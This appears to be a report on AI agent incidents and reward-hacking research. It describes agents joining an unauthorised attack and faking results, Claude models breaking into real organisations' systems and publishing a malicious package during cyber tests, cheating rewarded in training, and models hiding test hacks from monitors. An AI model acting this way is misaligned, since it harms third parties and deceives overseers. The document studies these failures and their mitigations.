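A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, on the grounds that this would be social engineering, and the agent that proposed the plan accepted the veto. But over 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

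The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them apparently small tests of the technique. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs available to its graders or monitors, which is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the transcripts it gave the investigators. According to both accounts, the agents were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. This broke a rule, which is the most serious kind of shortcut, even though the particular check they were trying to deceive did not exist.

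Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

In each run, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's systems and find a flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where to look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, the models could in fact reach the internet without having to break out of anything.

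Three models were involved, and they reacted differently when they saw signs that a target was real:

- An internal test model could not reach its fictional target and broke into a real company's application instead. It later noticed that the application had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in two it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of them.
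- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the environment was simulated, partly because the system's date was in 2026.

The internal model's attack looks like an honest mistake up to the point where it stopped, because the model was doing its assigned task with false information about where it was. Opus 4.7 had better information and carried on, although the prompt had not told it to stay away from any system.

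Mythos 5 is the most difficult case because it was wrong about its situation but had reasoned its way to the belief that let it continue. To publish the package, it needed an email account, which required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number before it found an email provider it could use. Like the Hugging Face attack, this was a long series of steps aimed at getting a flag.

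In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' alignment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, adds two problems with the models themselves. One is motivated reasoning, meaning that they may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other is a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet established whether the models knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real.

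The false statement about internet access can't explain every case. Anthropic notes that on 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave the model internet access.

The internal model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better but warns against drawing conclusions from a few runs in different scenarios.

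### What training had rewarded

Investigators cannot tell from what an agent wrote during an incident how it came to behave that way, so OpenAI looked for the cause in its training records. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and received the reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

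In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that agents increasingly probed systems outside the task during one of those runs.

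The research model had also been in training while agents could still use the first message board. Some tasks in that period were accidentally impossible, such as a spreadsheet exercise that needed online files the agent could not open. The model had therefore encountered the conditions of the July test before.

This history makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that training taught the behaviour. Cheating might have increased because the model was becoming more capable in general. OpenAI was also investigating its own product. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to study such questions after an incident, including whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation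 could take weeks or months.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks, using 80 of its real training environments that models had exploited or could exploit. The experiment included comparison models, which an incident lacks. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, the trained model attacked other systems, while the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment doesn't show that flawed tasks caused OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic does not claim that they are the only cause.

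### Counting incidents and complaints

One well-documented incident proves that something can happen, but the number of times it could have happened is usually missing or hard to interpret.

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. But that rate depends on how often a model failed to reach its intended target and came across a real one, so it is weak evidence of what a model would do in that position.

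For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched. The 1,200 on the message board were 6% of the total if it launched 20,000, or about 1.3% if it launched 90,000. Most of the 700 attackers joined after reading about other agents' success, so their decisions were not independent. If no agent had started a message board, there might have been no attack.

Reports from ordinary users cover a much wider range of situations, but the evidence for each one is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user-reported incidents of AI agents misbehaving. The project collects public posts from GitHub, where programmers report software problems, and from Hacker News, LessWrong and X. A language model sorts the posts into categories. The published count leaves out the posts from X, records from a separate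 incident database and any report the model labelled with a confidence below 0.9.

The label "reward hacking" is on 217 reports (6%), "metric spoofing" on 87 and "test tampering" on 45. A report can have several labels, so at most 349 reports, or about 10%, have at least one of these three. The most common label is "overeagerness", at 43%. The model rated 79% of the incidents as causing no real damage or only a loss the user could recover, and 3.4% as severe.

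The project describes these as reports and "not verified events". A confidence score of 0.9 applies to the language model's label for a post, not to the post's accuracy. A user who complains that an agent disabled a failing test may be right, or may have given it an ambiguous instruction. Users also can't see the agent's training, so the label "reward hacking" is a guess about behaviour that may have had another cause.

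The 6% is a share of complaints, not of all the work that agents do, and the collection has the same gaps as the researchers' catalogues of surprising behaviour. It probably understates reward hacking compared with destructive mistakes, because a deleted folder is obvious, while a test that passes for the wrong reason may go unnoticed for months. Its sources also attract mainly programmers and people interested in AI.

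METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and more selective. It contains 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, and METR scores each one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. In 25 of them the agent did both. This proportion may not hold for incidents in general, because METR chose which cases to document and may have chosen some because they involved concealment.

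## Experiments on reducing shortcuts

OpenAI's training records contained tasks in which cheating had earned reward, so one response to the July incident is to fix those tasks. But developers can fix only the flaws they find. Researchers have also tested keeping an agent close to human behaviour, penalising or blocking particular actions, and changing the instructions it receives during training.

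### AlphaStar's human prior

AlphaStar began by imitating human games. To keep reinforcement learning from moving the agent too far from human play, Vinyals and colleagues penalized it throughout training whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become less alike.

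Suppose people choose some action 40% of the time in a given situation and an agent chooses it 50% of the time. In one common form of the measure, the divergence is about 0.02. If people choose the action only 0.1% of the time and the agent still chooses it 50% of the time, the divergence is about 2.8. The penalty is therefore small for a slight change in a human habit but large for a habit that people almost never have.

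The team introduced the penalty to keep the agent exploring varied strategies, not to prevent shortcuts. They measured its effect by adding, one at a time, each way they used human games, in the same simplified set-up as the experiment on action limits.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
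| The same, with the penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with a reward for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning improved on the imitation policy by 464 points when the agent was penalised for departing from that policy, but by only 84 points without the penalty. The penalty probably helped because it kept the agent practising strategies that it would otherwise have abandoned after a few early losses. However, the imitation policy was trained on 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, and few tasks have such a record.

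The ratings don't show whether the penalty prevented shortcuts. Vinyals and colleagues credit the human prior with keeping the agent from exploiting its extra freedom to select units and target distant points. They cite TLO's statement, which doesn't mention either ability. A direct test would count how often agents used these abilities with and without the penalty.

The December 2018 agents were also first trained on human games, but they still developed bursts of combat actions that no professional clearly matched. Learning from human games can preserve bad habits too, as AlphaStar's spam-clicking suggests.

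### Comparing where agents end up

AlphaStar's penalty compares what two policies would do in the same situation. Developers often use a similar penalty when training language models on human feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this comparison can miss serious harm, because small differences in action can add up.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' diabetes simulation, the proxy reward prioritizes saving money on insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step makes similar choices, yet the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. By that comparison, an agent whose patients spend their time at dangerous glucose levels is very far from the base policy.

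They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which rises much faster when an agent visits states that the base policy almost never reaches. This gives a guarantee. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where both gains are improvements over the base policy, in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same proxy score is more trustworthy when the agent reached it without straying far.

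The table shows the true reward after training in four simulations, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
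| Proxy with a χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that came from optimising the proxy alone. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the action penalty kept the agent about as good as the base policy. The occupancy penalty did better in every environment. In traffic and glucose, it closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it closed only 11%. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and keeping the agent near a mediocre base policy can't supply that information.

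These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who could measure only a proxy could not choose the strength this way. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the occupancy penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, but it needs a second neural network, trained alongside the agent, to estimate how far the agent has strayed.

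For a language model that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. The true reward there was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter more for agents that use tools over many steps.

A later experiment at Meta suggests that a light penalty may do little. For *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on programming problems whose tests a model could trick. They added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 for departing from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, but all four models still learned to hack. The team didn't try other weights in that experiment, so it shows only that a weight of 0.01 was not enough to prevent hacking.

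### A price on collisions

Designers who know which behavior they object to can penalize it directly. Sony AI needed such a penalty for Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that drives in a realistic racing game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agent earned reward for progress around the track and lost reward for leaving the course, hitting a wall or losing traction.

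When the agent was rewarded only for progress, it learned to follow the car in front instead of racing it if that car was fast enough, because following earned a large reward without the risk of a crash. The team therefore also rewarded the agent for gaining ground on nearby opponents and took away a proportional amount when they gained ground on it. An agent that repeatedly passed a car and dropped back would gain nothing, unlike the CoastRunners boat, which could keep scoring by hitting targets that reappeared.

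Sophy needed a goal beyond winning, because drivers must also respect rules of conduct. These rules are ambiguous. Some contact is acceptable, and human stewards judge each incident in context. The game's data showed Sophy when a collision had happened but not who was at fault.

The team tried several penalties based on an analysis of each collision. As the penalties modelled blame more closely, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive, probably because any rule for blame leaves some harmful contact unpenalised. If the rule misses half of the collisions that an agent causes, the expected penalty is half what the designers intended, and training favours the kinds of collision that the rule misses. For the final races, the team penalised Sophy for every collision regardless of fault, and more heavily if the contact was probably unacceptable.

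Wurman and colleagues tested versions of the agent Sophy in races between two teams of four cars, and compared team scores with a rough count of questionable collisions. Removing parts of the collision penalty made Sophy notably more aggressive. Stewards and test drivers judged these versions much too unsporting.

The agents' behavior also depended on their opponents in training. Agents that had raced only the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, while those that had raced an aggressive opponent became less competitive. Racing copies of Sophy did not prepare agents well for racing people, who may brake a fraction of a second earlier at a difficult corner. An agent that isn't trained for this will hit them from behind. The team settled on a mixture of opponents.

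Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the goal as racing "aggressively…but not too aggressively". In October 2021, four cars driven by the agent, Sophy, beat four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52, so the agent could race with restraint and still win. However, penalizing an agent for collisions regardless of fault gives it a reason to yield to a driver who is in the wrong. People also had to judge each version of the agent, because the number of collisions did not show which ones were fair.

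### Blocking the action itself

Penalties can fail even when they are large enough in theory. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) compared penalising an action with blocking it in three Atari games. In Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote, and the researchers treated any death on the first level as a catastrophe.

For 4.5 hours, a person watched a slowed-down version of the game. Whenever the agent was about to make a fatal move, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

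Deaths on the first level fell from one in 200 frames without supervision to one in 10,000. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden outcomes were easier to recognise, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well.

For comparison, other agents had the same human supervision at first but afterwards received only the penalty. In Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the best score of unsupervised agents by 15,000 points, so an agent could never gain by dying. Yet in all three games, the agents went on causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Once an agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it gradually lost its estimate of how bad the area was and had to enter it again to relearn. A neural network that keeps learning may therefore return to an area that a perfect optimiser would avoid.

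Blocking has a different weakness, which is that the agent can find situations the Blocker misjudges, as it did in Road Runner. A Blocker learns from what one agent did early in training, and a better agent reaches places the earlier one never reached. If getting past the Blocker also led to more reward, training would teach the agent to seek out those situations, just as it teaches an agent to exploit an opponent's blind spot. The Pong Blocker did much better, stopping several other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area.

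The main drawback is the amount of human time required. Saunders and colleagues calculated that their method would need years of supervision for some other Atari games. It also works only if events are slow enough for a person to step in and a last-moment correction can still prevent the harm, but many strategic mistakes happen long before their consequences appear.

### Forbidding, allowing and requesting hacks

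Instructions require far fewer resources than supervision, and Hu and colleagues tested how well models follow them when breaking them is rewarded. The models earned reward when their code passed a set of tests, but three tricks could make the testing software report success for a wrong solution. For example, the code could shut the software down with a success signal before the software recorded any failure.

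The researchers explained all three tricks to the models in the prompt and varied one passage of it. Different versions of the passage asked the models to hack, said that passing the tests was their only goal, made no judgement about hacking, forbade it, or added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do it.

In every version, more code passed the tests as training went on, but almost all of it was hacked, and the share that passed a stricter check stayed near zero. The two prohibitions delayed hacking and modestly reduced it.

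This was a severe test of an instruction because the models could rarely solve the problems honestly, already knew the tricks and earned full reward for disobeying. In CheatBench, by contrast, a reminder to work independently nearly ended GPT-6 Astra's cheating. Astra had finished its training, so nothing in the test reinforced disobedience. An instruction may therefore work well on a finished model but fail during training that rewards disobedience.

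The wording had a larger effect on what the models wrote about their hacks. Claude Opus 4.8 read the reasoning behind each confirmed hack and judged whether that reasoning made the hack visible. The table gives the percentage of hacks for which it did.

| Instruction | Qwen 14B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please hack | 98.0 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 99.3 |
| Passing is the only goal | 99.0 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
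| No judgement | 2.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 100.0 |
| Do not hack | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 88.6 |
| Only misaligned AIs hack | 1.0 | 1.7 | 59.3 | 89.9 |

The smaller Qwen model disclosed almost all of its hacks unless the prompt forbade them, in which case it hid almost all of them. The reward for the written reasoning depended only on its format, so it did not reward concealment. Gemma, however, usually disclosed its hacks even when the prompt forbade them, and the larger Qwen model hid them even without a prohibition.

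After training under the harshest prohibition, the smaller Qwen model still identified the tricks as hacks when the researchers asked about them in general, so forgetting doesn't explain the concealment. When they asked about code it might write itself, the model more often described the tricks as a way to prevent hacking. Developers who rely on a prohibition may therefore reduce hacking slightly but get much less warning when it happens.

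### Inoculation prompting

Giving a model permission to hack can be useful even when it doesn't reduce hacking, because it may limit what else the model learns. Hu and colleagues took their five instructions from a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied models that had learned to hack in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. These models also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

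The experiment changed the prompt but kept the same tests and reward. A hack earned as much as before, so training did not discourage it. But when a model hacks against its developers' wishes, the reward reinforces disobedience along with the hack, and the model may then disobey in other tasks. If the prompt allows the hack, the model is following its instructions, so it has less misconduct to generalise from.

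This technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested it in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. The researchers added an instruction to each training prompt asking for code that would work on that test and fail on other inputs, then removed the instruction when they tested the model.

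Models trained this way hacked less and solved more problems than models trained on the same examples without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, the model performed better than it had before training, even though all its training examples were hacks. It could still learn correct syntax and how to follow a request from those examples. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing in C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come simply from using a different prompt in training.

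Here the hacking itself declined, whereas in Anthropic's experiment it persisted. A likely reason is that fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples, so an instruction can't add more hacks to it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and a prompt that invites hacking can produce more hacks for the reward to reinforce. Wichers and colleagues suggest collecting the attempts with the ordinary prompt and adding the instruction only when the algorithm updates the model, but they had not yet tried this.

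The method's success depends heavily on wording. In an experiment on sycophancy, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked well, but changing "behave" to "respond" made it much less effective. Instructions that strongly brought out the unwanted behaviour before training tended to work best, so developers can choose among candidates by testing for this, though they still have to know which behaviour to name.

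Inoculated models may also still show the behaviour under other prompts. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), examined models trained on insecure code with a prompt that called them malicious and evil. The models showed no emergent misalignment under ordinary prompts, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought it back. Even telling them that they wrote secure code brought back some of it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) claims more broadly that common interventions can leave models with emergent misalignment that appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A safety test that uses only ordinary prompts could miss this misalignment.

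### Which remedies remove the incentive

The incentive to take a shortcut disappears only when the shortcut no longer raises the agent's expected reward. An action cap removes the advantage of acting faster than the cap allows, and Sophy's collision penalty nearly removed the incentive to collide because the game detected every contact. A penalty for straying from human behaviour discourages shortcuts in general, including ones nobody has thought of, but a shortcut can still pass if it adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. Blocking stops the attempts that the Blocker detects and pushes the agent towards those it misses. Prohibitions and inoculation don't change the reward. In the reinforcement learning experiments, models kept hacking, and these methods mainly changed what the models disclosed or what else they learned.

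The most direct way to remove a coding agent's incentive to use shortcuts is a better check, though this too can move the problem elsewhere. The stricter check that Hu and colleagues used for auditing runs the model's function directly and compares the answers as text, which defeats all three tricks. But in their second experiment, where models had learned about the tricks from documents before reinforcement learning, the Qwen models sometimes passed this check as well, mainly by hard-coding the expected answers. If the stricter check had been used to assign the reward, hard-coding would have been the natural next shortcut.

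Hidden tests would catch that trick, and a reviewer might catch others. Hu and colleagues also asked coding agents to review their own work, which reduced hacking in every model they tested, though most still hacked sometimes. Separate AI reviewers blocked most hacks, but the strictest ones also rejected some genuine solutions, and most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the ordinary tests. If such a reviewer decided the reward, agents would still be rewarded for the hacks it accepted, and its rejection of honest solutions would weaken their incentive to work honestly.
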